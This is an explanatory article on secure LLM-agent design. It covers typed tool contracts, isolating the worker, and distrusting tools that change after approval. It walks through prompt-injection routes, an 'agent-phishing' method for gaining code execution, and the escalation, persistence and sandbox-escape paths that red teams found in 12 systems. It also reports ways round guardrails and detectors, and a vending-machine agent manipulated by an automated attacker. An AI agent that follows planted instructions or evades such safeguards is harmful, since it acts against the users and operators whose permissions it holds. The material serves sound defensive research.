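# Design principles for secure LLM agents: typed contracts, isolated output and tools that change during a run

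## How an LLM agent acts, and where it can be attacked

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, chooses actions as well as words. Ordinary software around the model carries out those actions, such as searching the web, reading and writing files, running programs and sending messages. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent as a decision-maker in a closed loop. In its account, the generative model proposes what to do next, and the architecture around it validates, carries out, limits and records the proposals.

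An LLM agent acts with the permissions its user gave it, so an attacker who misleads one may be able to steal a password or alter a program, whereas misleading a chatbot only produces bad text. Attackers often have the opportunity, because much of what an agent reads comes from people the user has never met. How much harm they can do depends on what the surrounding software allows.

### The agent loop

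For example, a software project might keep its code in a repository, which stores its files and their history, and let anyone on the internet file a bug report in its issue tracker. The maintainer runs an agent with four tools. One is remote and reads the issue tracker. The other three edit files in a copy of the repository, run the project's tests, and open a pull request (a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging). The maintainer asks the agent to fix the crash in report 212.

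What follows is the agent loop, the repeated cycle in which a model chooses a tool call, the call runs, and the result joins what the model reads next:

1. The maintainer's request enters the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes anything. The operator's standing instructions, the system prompt, come before it.
2. The agent software adds the tool definitions. Each gives a tool's name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The schema for the tracker tool might ask for a single integer, the report number.
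3. The model writes a tool call, naming a tool and filling in its arguments. At this point the call is only text, and nothing outside the model has changed.
4. The agent software reads the call and runs it, by sending a request to the tracker's server or by starting a command on the machine that holds the repository copy.
5. The tool result comes back and the software appends it to the context. For the first call that result is the text of report 212, which a stranger wrote. An error message is a tool result too.
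6. The model reads the longer context and writes another call. It opens the file that the report mentions, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the same cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. In ReAct, a common variant, the model writes out some reasoning before each tool call. This leaves a trace that a person can audit, but Nowaczyk points out that the loop can still keep running if nothing limits it.

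The fifth step deserves the most attention because each tool result helps determine the agent's next choice. After a dozen turns, most of the context may be text that neither the maintainer nor the operator wrote.

### Which components to trust

Four components take part in the loop, and they deserve very different amounts of trust.

| Component | Role | In the bug-fixing example | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
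| Planner | Decides which tool to call next | The language model | No: hostile text in its context can steer its output |
| Orchestrator | Runs the loop, holds the secrets, enforces policy | The agent software, with the access token for the repository | Yes |
| Worker | Environment where the agent's commands and generated code run | A separate machine with a copy of the repository | No: it runs code that the planner or a stranger wrote |
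| Tools | Carry out calls and return results | Tracker reader, file editor, test runner, pull-request opener | Only as far as the orchestrator can check them |

Dehghantanha puts the planning model's weights and system prompt inside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. The software that executes tool calls and the store of secrets belong there as well. The same survey also treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before anything runs. The two positions are compatible because an attacker who replaces the weights compromises the whole system, but even genuine weights can produce a hostile command if the context contains hostile text. Built-in guardrails help but are not sufficient, so operators have to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches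 it.

That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and it shifts responsibility to the orchestrator. Nowaczyk divides that responsibility further, between a tool router and an execution sandbox. The router turns the planner's proposals into concrete calls and refuses those that are ill-typed or against policy, while the sandbox contains the side effects of the calls that run. In the example, the router is part of the orchestrator, and the sandbox encloses the worker.

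### How the agent reaches its tools

The issue tracker runs on somebody else's server, and most agent software now reaches such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three participants. The host is the AI application. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across a network. The client is a connector that the host creates for each server. The client requests the definitions of the server's tools, and the host merges the definitions from all its servers into one registry for the model to read. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, and the host adds the result to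 the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that a person should always be able to deny a call and that the list of tools may change over time. Enforcement is up to whoever builds the host, because the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, as its specification acknowledges.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in untrusted data that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The term also covers hostile prompts that users type themselves, which Dehghantanha calls the direct form. The maintainer in the example is honest, so the relevant form is the indirect one, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a bug report.

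One of the survey's scenarios resembles the bug-fixing case. A user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set up a local copy. The project's introductory file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant copies the file into the model's context, the model calls the command-line tool, and the attacker's program runs on the user's machine. The attack succeeded because the assistant treated retrieved text as an instruction and nothing checked the command before it ran, so a defence at either point would have stopped it.

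The first point is hard to defend because a language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words). The system prompt, request, tool definitions and bug report all arrive in that sequence. A database, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart. A programmer fixes the query first and supplies a customer's name afterwards as a value, and the database never interprets that name as a command, whatever characters it contains. For a language model, special markers can show where each part of the sequence begins, and training can make the model more likely to obey the parts with higher authority. But this is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the bug report from influencing the next tool call. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent has to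 settle what counts as instruction and what counts as data before it uses any tool, and that if this decision is unstable, every later safeguard is weaker.

Removing all instructions from the data would not solve the problem in the example either. A good bug report contains many instructions, such as which version to install, which file to open and which command to run to reproduce the crash, and the agent is supposed to follow some of them. Whether a command in report 212 reproduces a crash or steals a password depends on what the command does, which is hard to tell from its grammar.

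Bug reports are only one way for an attacker to reach the agent. The Model Context Protocol advises clients to pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call. Whoever writes the error message therefore writes into the model's context. Tool definitions enter the context even earlier. Jing and colleagues note that the model often reads a tool's description before it uses the tool, and that the description can bias which tool it picks.

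### Three older ideas

Much of the defence of LLM agents reuses what engineers learned from running untrusted programs long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained the mechanics of protecting stored information from unauthorised use and set out eight design principles. They offered these principles because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws, and penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all ended in unauthorised access. The principles are still taught, and Levchenko (2017) reprints them in *Principles* for a university course on computer security.

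Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. The bug-fixing agent needs to read reports and propose changes, but it doesn't need a token that can merge those changes or delete the repository. Without such a token, a successful injection does less damage.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences from this principle, and both are troublesome for agents. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An orchestrator can see that a call came from the planner, but it cannot determine from the call alone whether the maintainer's request or a sentence in the bug report led to it. Second, designers should be sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and they must update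 any remembered results when authority changes. A user's one-time approval of a tool is one such result.

A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny any action that isn't explicitly permitted. A designer who lists permitted actions will sometimes forget one, but somebody will notice when the agent fails at a legitimate task. If the list is of forbidden actions instead, a forgotten entry lets the agent do something that should have been blocked, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

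Privilege separation builds these ideas into a program's structure. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, the widely used software for logging in to remote computers. They split the server into a small privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged process that handles all the network traffic, so an attacker reaches the unprivileged process first. To do anything that requires privilege, the unprivileged process sends the monitor a request. The monitor checks that the request is valid at the current stage of the login, then carries it out and returns the result. An invalid request makes the monitor shut down. The private key never leaves the monitor, because the unprivileged process can request a signature but no request returns the key.

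For this change, Provos and colleagues altered only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines of code and added roughly 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Afterwards about two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without privilege. The design would have limited the damage from several known security holes, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. They estimated that it would do the same for two thirds of future bugs, but this figure is rougher because it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. They also warned that the interface to the monitor itself becomes a target.

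In an agent, the orchestrator corresponds to the monitor, and the planner and worker correspond to the exposed process. The parallel is useful, but it makes the agent look safer than it is. OpenSSH's monitor accepts a short table of requests and can check whether each one is legitimate. An agent's request may be well-formed and within its permissions but still serve the attacker, as with a pull request that fixes the crash and adds a hidden back door. Even in OpenSSH, an attacker who takes over the process after login holds the logged-in user's privileges, and those may be all an attacker wants from an agent working on that user's behalf.

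### The three boundaries

Jing and colleagues classify the failures of agent systems by five boundaries, which separate the agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the outside environment. Most of the risk for the bug-fixing agent is at three boundaries, two of which fit that scheme.

One boundary lies between the planner and its tools. The planner sends calls across it, and the tools return definitions, results and error messages. If any text may cross, text from an untrusted source can determine the planner's next decision and lead to an action. The first principle protects this boundary by requiring that components exchange only what a typed contract permits. A typed contract is a machine-checked statement of the values, effects and conditions that may cross. For instance, a contract on the pull-request tool could limit calls to a single repository.

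The worker needs a boundary between it and everything else. Running the tests executes the project's code, the planner's edits and any packages that either pulls in, and some of that code may be hostile even if the planner has behaved correctly. The danger continues after the run, because people and other programs will later open the files and patches the worker leaves behind. Confinement, as Saltzer and Schroeder called it, provides part of the protection needed. It means giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The second principle goes further and protects the boundary by isolating everything the agent produces, from the code it runs to the files, messages and memory entries it leaves behind.

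The remaining boundary is between a tool as the user approved it and the same tool as it is now. Suppose the maintainer reads the tracker tool's description on Monday and allows the agent to use it. By Thursday the server may provide a different description, or it may keep the description and return something else. This can happen even if the operator is honest. Dehghantanha's list of adversaries includes attackers who take over a service the agent already relies on, as well as those who publish a harmless-looking plugin that waits for a trigger. The third principle is therefore never to assume that a tool will behave as it did when the user approved it. A client can at least compare Thursday's description with Monday's, but it cannot see the code on the remote server, which can change while the tool's definition stays the same.

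## What red teams have found in agent loops

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that do red-teaming themselves, which means agents that probe websites and servers for security holes with little or no human help. They examined 12 popular open-source systems and followed the attacks from the first thing an agent reads to the computer it runs on.

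A security-testing agent is an extreme case because its work involves visiting hostile machines and it usually has far more privileges than a bug-fixing agent would need. But it has the same planner, orchestrator and worker, and Pasquini and colleagues argue that their conclusions apply to other agents too. In their view, a system that can contain a model under deliberate attack can also contain one that makes mistakes on its own. They work at Cracken, which sells AI security testing, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But they name the exact version of each system they attacked, so others can check the results.

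### An attacker who controls only the target

The attacker in the study controls only the machine under test and doesn't know who the user is or which agent will arrive. Pasquini and colleagues also favoured the defenders by switching on every optional sandbox and guardrail, and by assuming that operators change default passwords and wipe the worker after each job.

They divide an attack into five stages. "Host" here means the operator's own computer, which differs from its meaning in the Model Context Protocol.

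1. Foothold: the attacker misleads the agent into running the attacker's code in the worker.
2. Escalation: from the worker, the attacker reaches the orchestrator and its secrets.
3. Persistence: the attacker changes something that survives when the operator wipes the worker.
4. Escape: the attacker gets out of the sandbox.
5. Host compromise: the attacker runs code on the operator's computer and can go after anything else there.

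Ordinary prompt injection was no longer a reliable way to gain the foothold, because current models usually recognise planted instructions, so the researchers used a deception they call agent-phishing. The target machine offers a program that the agent seems to need for its task. The agent downloads the program, inspects it, finds nothing malicious and runs it. The program contains a bug that looks like an honest programmer's mistake, and data from the same machine triggers the bug and gives the attacker control of the worker. Filters that look for hostile instructions don't detect the attack because it contains no text telling the model to disobey anybody.

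To measure how often the attack works, Pasquini and colleagues copied the prompts and tools of ten of the agents into a common framework. They ran each one with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against three decoys. The model ran the program in 176 of 180 runs, or 97.8%. In the other four, it declined to start a security test.

Each combination ran only once, and the same team designed all the decoys. The agents' work also gave them a reason to run whatever unlocked the next step, so the 97.8% figure can't be applied to agents in general. But an attacker may not need such an elaborate trick against the bug-fixing agent, because running the project's tests already means running other people's code.

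### From the worker to the host

What an attacker could do after the foothold depended on the software around the model.

| What the attacker obtained | Systems affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Code execution in the worker | 12 |
| Use of the worker against any outside target, past any guardrails | 12 |
| Secrets, such as the keys that pay for model access | 11 |
| Lasting control through altered code or settings | 10 |
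| Some form of access to the host | 10 |
| Full code execution on the host | 8 |

Three of the systems have no sandbox, so the attacker's foothold was already on the host. The researchers gained some access to the host in seven of the nine sandboxed systems, including full code execution in five. They found no reliable route to the host in the other two, Artemis and STRIX, though one may still exist.

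One recurring design flaw was a directory that the worker could write to and the orchestrator later loaded as code or settings. PentestGPT kept its configuration in such a directory, so an attacker who controlled the worker could plant a command there for the orchestrator to run at the next start. RedAmon shared the source code of its tool servers in the same way. An attacker could alter that code, and the changes would survive the deletion of the worker because the files were stored on the host. The tools would then keep their names but behave differently.

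Another recurring flaw was giving the worker access to secrets it didn't need. The worker runs commands and doesn't need the key to the language model or the records of earlier jobs. Yet many of the systems put the worker and the orchestrator in a single container, a package that gives programs their own view of files and network while they share the host's operating-system kernel. RedAmon used separate containers but gave both the same internal key, which opened the stored sessions of every user on the platform.

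Some orchestrators also accepted requests from an internal network without checking who sent them. AIRecon's worker could reach the interface through which users talk to the agent. A message sent that way looked like a user's request, so the model complied, and one of its tools ran code on the host instead of in the worker. RedAmon had a similar unchecked interface for skills, which are packaged instructions that the agent software loads into the model's context. An attacker could use it to store a new skill that would influence later sessions.

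Seven of the 12 systems had guardrails, and all seven checked only the tool calls that the planner wrote. RedAmon, for example, blocks calls aimed at about 150 sensitive domains, including government sites and banks. An attacker who has code running in the worker doesn't need a tool call, and none of these systems monitored network traffic. Even without an attacker in the worker, a command the guardrail would block can pass if it is inside a script.

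Excess privileges caused much of the remaining damage. Port scanners and similar tools need low-level network access that containers don't normally have, and designers tended to grant it to the whole worker. Some also gave a container access to the container software's control interface, which effectively lets it control the host.

### Designing for a compromised model

Pasquini and colleagues conclude from these results that designers should build the system as if the model will behave maliciously, then limit the damage. Because a security-testing agent has to run unfamiliar programs, they don't believe any practical restriction on its actions could rule out every abuse. A determined attacker will therefore eventually get code running in the worker. The designer should treat the worker as hostile from the start, which means separating it strictly from the orchestrator and moving files between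 them only through a narrow, inspected channel.

Privilege separation in OpenSSH follows the same reasoning, and the rule leaves similar problems open. A compromised worker can still attack whatever its network policy lets it reach, and a poisoned memory entry can mislead a later session. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They don't report attacking a system built to their design, so the case for it rests on argument and on the failures of the systems they broke.

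Containment also does little about harm that the agent's permissions allow, such as a pull request with a hidden back door. The chance of misleading the model matters a great deal in these cases, which is a good reason to invest in better-trained models and in detectors that screen what the models read.

Pasquini and colleagues agree, writing that their assumption doesn't make preventive defences less valuable, but that the system's security shouldn't depend on those defences always succeeding. Their own experience supports the case for training, since ordinary planted instructions mostly failed. OpenAI trains its GPT models to resist injection and adds other layers of protection, but still calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem". Measurements of how much training and detectors lower the risk depend heavily on how researchers test.

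### Measuring attacks and useful work together

The standard test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each test case pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task from the same setting, such as sending money to the attacker. The workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks give 240 cases, and the four settings together had 629 in the first release. The total has since passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

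For each pair, the benchmark plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email, and the agent then works on the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker. Using a language model as the judge would take the designers less effort, but the injected text might mislead the judge as well.

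Debenedetti and colleagues report three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the agent does its user's tasks, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. One likely reason is that weak models often failed at the attacker's task, as they did at the user's.

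Debenedetti and colleagues also used the benchmark to test a defence in which the model chooses the tools a task requires before it reads any untrusted data, and can use no others. With GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. Many of the user tasks only needed tools that read information, so the model had not selected the tools the attacker needed to send or change something. The defence cannot help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attacker's, which was true of 17% of the cases. It also fails when the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read some of the data.

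An attack's success also depends on where the attacker's text enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo tasks on 13 models and put the same text either in a tool's result or in its description. Moving the text from the result to the description raised the attack's success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% against Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% against GPT-4.1. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the move changed which model was safer. For most models it exposed little extra risk (the median was 1.4 percentage points), so the finding matters mainly for comparing models and for the few that are badly exposed. The effectiveness of defences also varied with the text's location. Repeating the user's request protected well against hostile results but much less well against hostile descriptions.

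The agent in a simulated test may also differ from the one an operator runs. In *MiDojo* (2026), the enterprise software company Red Hat describes software that places fake tools between a working agent and the outside world. Each fake tool can pass a call on to the real one, alter what comes back or record what the agent does. Like AgentDojo, MiDojo scores security and utility separately. It doesn't count a test as a success for the defence if the agent never read the planted text, so an agent can't appear robust just because it missed the attack.

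### Attackers who adapt

All of these numbers depend on the attacker's effort. Researchers who test a defence with a fixed list of attacks learn only whether it stops those attacks. A real attacker will study the defence and try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Their automated attacks repeatedly try candidate texts, score the results and use the scores to write better candidates. They ran versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. Some defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others target prompt injection.

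Two of the defences change only the prompt. One uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Of the separate detectors, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the most resistant, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

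These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger with a bug report may lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues defend the setup by saying that they wanted to know whether a defence can hold, and that the effort needed to break it was a separate matter. They still call detectors a "useful—but limited" component, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences they broke try to make a model resist hostile text or a detector recognise it, and none limits what the agent can do after that fails. The results are therefore evidence against using filters and training alone, but they provide little evidence about sandboxes or typed contracts.

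### Training against an automated attacker

The sharpest improvement in model training comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. The work follows OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

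GPT-Red learned through self-play, with the attacker and defenders training at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and still completing their original task, which discourages them from refusing everything to stay safe. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate training material for GPT-5.6.

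GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not seen in training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The previous year, Nasr and colleagues found that people did better than an automated search. On a subset of scenarios, people collectively succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. The two contests used different targets and rules, but automated attackers have clearly become much stronger. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at that price too, and cancel another customer's order.

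The defending models improved as well. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections and scores above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capability. These are the company's own figures, and the 0.05% measures resistance to the same attacker that generated the training material. GPT-Red can revise its attacks as it goes, but its training ended before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed more often, and OpenAI plans stronger versions of GPT-Red.

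Even if accurate, a rate that low still leaves an agent that anyone can write to at risk. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them at 0.05% each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator might well notice a thousand hostile bug reports. Training is valuable because it makes attacks harder, but the operator still has to plan for an attack that succeeds.

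### What complete agents scored in 2026

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison. DTap simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce, across 14 fields of work. Its benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,998 tasks in which a third party attacks an honest user's agent, and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. As in AgentDojo, code checks the final state of each service. The table shows utility on ordinary tasks and the results for third-party attacks, the kind that threaten the maintainer.

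| Agent software | Model | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
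| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, although by their own figures OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against third-party attacks. Attack rates can mislead when read alone. GPT-OSS-120B's rate, for example, is fairly low, but it completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks.

The two GPT-5.2 rows are the most useful for a designer. With the same model, moving from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw reduced successful attacks from 46.7% to 35.6% and lowered utility by two points. Some of the difference may come from the order in which the software runs tool calls. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built on OpenAI's and Google's software carry out a harmful action and then refuse it. They suspect that these systems send tool calls in batches, which gives the model little chance to consider one result before the next call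 runs.

Success rates again varied widely by attack route. Attacks on Google's software with Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 26.7% of the time through the content of services such as email, 63.4% through tool descriptions and 83.3% through skills. Text that the agent software installs as part of the agent's setup seems to influence the model more than text it reads during a task.

DTap's figures don't show how often attacks would succeed in the wild. An automated red-teamer tuned each attack against an agent with GPT-5.1, and the researchers kept only the attacks that succeeded. That selection raises the rates, perhaps most for agents with closely related models. The researchers then used the same attacks on every other agent, which lowers the rates compared with what an attacker could achieve by adapting to each one. The benchmark doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's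 results.

### Matching the flaws to the principles

Most of the flaws these studies found are in the software around the model, so designers can fix them without waiting for better training. The studies provide the most evidence on isolation. RedAmon's writable tool servers are also an example of tools that can change after approval, though Pasquini and colleagues did not set out to study that problem.

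| Design flaw | What it gives an attacker | Principle that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal services accept any request from the worker | Control over the orchestrator | Typed contracts: accept only declared requests from an authenticated sender |
| Text from outside can pass for the user's words | Influence over the planner's next call | Typed contracts: admit tool results only as declared data |
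| Guardrails check only the arguments of a tool call | Freedom to act once code runs in the worker | Isolation: enforce limits from outside the worker |
| The worker holds secrets | Keys and records of other jobs | Isolation: keep secrets in the orchestrator |
| The orchestrator loads files that the worker can write | Code execution in the orchestrator, even after a reset | Isolation: treat every file from the worker as hostile |
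| The worker has more system privileges than its task needs | A route to the host | Isolation: grant each privilege only to the tool that needs it |
| Memory and skills pass unchecked into later sessions | A way back in after the operator wipes the worker | Isolation: treat stored text as hostile output too |
| A tool's code or description can change after approval | Hostile behaviour under a familiar name | No lasting trust in tools: check again after approval and limit what each tool can do |

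## Typed contracts on tool calls

A proposed tool call is only text until the orchestrator runs it, so the orchestrator can block it before it has any effect. A typed contract gives the orchestrator a definite specification to check the call against. The simplest contracts specify only the form of a call. Stronger ones also restrict its values and effects, and some depend on what the user asked for.

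### From proposed call to execution

Suppose the planner has fixed the crash in report 212 and proposes a pull request. The orchestrator should handle the proposal in five steps:

1. Parse it. The orchestrator turns the planner's text into a tool name and a set of named arguments. If the text doesn't parse, the orchestrator refuses the call and doesn't guess what the model meant.
2. Check the schema. The tool must exist, and every argument must be present and have the right type.
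3. Check conditions on the values. The branch must exist, for example, and it must belong to report 212.
4. Check authority for this task. Opening a pull request makes sense if the maintainer asked for a fix, but not if the maintainer asked for a summary of the report.
5. Execute or refuse. The orchestrator either runs the call with its own access token or returns a short error, and the planner can then propose something else.

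The orchestrator must also run the tool with exactly the values it checked. If it checks a parsed copy and then pastes the original text into a command, the receiving program may parse that text differently. Dehghantanha lists ambiguous types and unsafe joining of arguments among the ways attackers misuse tools, and cites a count of 19 remote-code-execution flaws across 11 agent frameworks.

### A schema for opening pull requests

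Tool schemas usually follow JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the shape of data. A definition for the example agent's tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "open_pull_request",
  "description": "Propose the committed changes for review.",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "report_number": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
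      "branch": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^fix/[0-9]{1,6}$"},
      "change_type": {"type": "string",
                      "enum": ["bug_fix", "test_only", "documentation"]},
      "title": {"type": "string"},
      "summary": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["report_number", "branch", "change_type",
                 "title", "summary"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

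The branch name must match a pattern, and the type of change must be one of three listed values. The schema has no argument for the repository or the target branch. The orchestrator fills in both, so nothing the planner writes can send the pull request elsewhere. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) calls this kind of constraint capability-bound, meaning that a component lacks the capability to violate it. Leaving an argument out is therefore safer than including it and checking its value.

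### How constrained decoding works

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick. The software turns the schema into a grammar, works out which tokens could come next in a valid call, and rules out the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the software samples from

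p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), with the sum over all u in A, if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

For instance, once the model starts writing the value of `change_type`, it can choose only tokens that continue one of the three listed values. It can't write a fourth value, even if text in a bug report would otherwise make one much more likely.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a page of developer documentation, promises that with this setting the arguments follow the schema and the tool's name is one the developer supplied. If a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, the model will write 2 and never "two". OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a similar guarantee, with limits that matter to someone designing a contract:

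- The service supports only part of JSON Schema. It accepts patterns, numeric ranges and lists of values, but for fine-tuned models it doesn't support patterns or ranges.
- A schema can have up to 5,000 properties, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values.
- Every field is compulsory. A designer who wants an optional field has to allow an empty value (null).
- The output may not fit the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit.

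Both companies reasonably present the feature as a way to avoid validating and retrying badly formatted output. A secure orchestrator still has to validate every call, because constrained decoding only affects what the model writes. The compromised workers in AIRecon and RedAmon sent requests straight to internal services, so constrained decoding would not have affected them.

The guarantee also covers only the output's form. OpenAI warns that valid output can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent values when its input is unrelated to the schema. The pull request with a hidden back door, for example, would fit the schema above.

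### A well-typed call that does harm

Pasquini and colleagues give an example of a tool whose type is too wide. The tool, `write_report(file_name: str, content: str)`, runs in the orchestrator and saves a report where the user can read it. Its designer wants it to write only to `/home/reports/`.

Suppose an attacker tricks the planner into proposing a file name whose path leads out of that directory to a startup script. Both arguments are strings, so the call passes the schema check. If the tool simply joins the name to the directory, it writes the attacker's content to the startup script, which the orchestrator's shell runs the next time it starts. The attacker then controls the orchestrator, although the planner only had permission to write reports.

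The designer could limit a report's name to lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, up to 40 characters, and have the tool add the ending `.md` itself. No permitted name then contains a slash or a dot, so the call can't write outside the directory or create a file with an ending that makes another program run it. The designer could go further and remove the name argument, leaving the orchestrator to number the reports.

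| Type of the file name | Can the call write outside the directory? | Can it overwrite another report? | Can the report mislead its reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Up to 40 letters, digits and hyphens | No | Yes | Yes |
| No argument; the orchestrator assigns a new number | No | No | Yes |

The last column doesn't change, because the tool is useful only if the content is free text. Pasquini and colleagues prefer to run such tools in the worker rather than the orchestrator, because a mistake in the contract does less damage there.

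### Why a command is hard to check as text

Many agents have one general tool that takes a shell command as a string. The shell expands variables and aliases in the string, and the command can start other interpreters or run files, so countless different strings can have the same effect. A rule that searches the text for forbidden words would have to cover all of them. Pasquini and colleagues found that simple aliases or changes to the arguments got past most of the command and domain lists they tested. One system, xalgorix, also checked for commands hidden by base64 encoding, which is only one way to disguise a command.

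Even a command that isn't meant to deceive may not show everything it will change. In *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a second model reviewed an agent's shell commands before they ran. The commands that made the changes named only 39 of the 54 objects affected. In three runs, a script had selected the other 15 with a filter, so a reviewer could not have listed them from the command alone.

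The bug-fixing agent could instead have a `run_tests` tool whose only argument names one of the project's test suites. The orchestrator would start a fixed program with that name as its argument, without using a shell. This contract limits the calls the planner can make, but the tests can still do whatever the worker's sandbox allows.

### Conditions before and after a call

Some rules depend on more than the shape of the arguments. JSON Schema can require a report number and a branch name, but it can't require the number in the branch name to match the report number. Software engineers have long expressed such rules as preconditions, which must hold before an operation runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. *Soteria* (2026) applies the idea to agents by defining a tool's contract as a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the inputs and outputs. A run conforms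 if every call satisfies its precondition and the whole sequence of calls and results satisfies the agent's general rules.

For the pull-request tool, P might require that the branch belongs to report 212, that the changes affect only source and test files, and that the tests passed. The orchestrator should check these facts itself where it can. It can read the commit to see which files changed, but the test result comes from the worker, and a compromised worker can fake it. Q might require that there is exactly one new pull request, that it contains the commit the orchestrator examined, and that it is still waiting for review.

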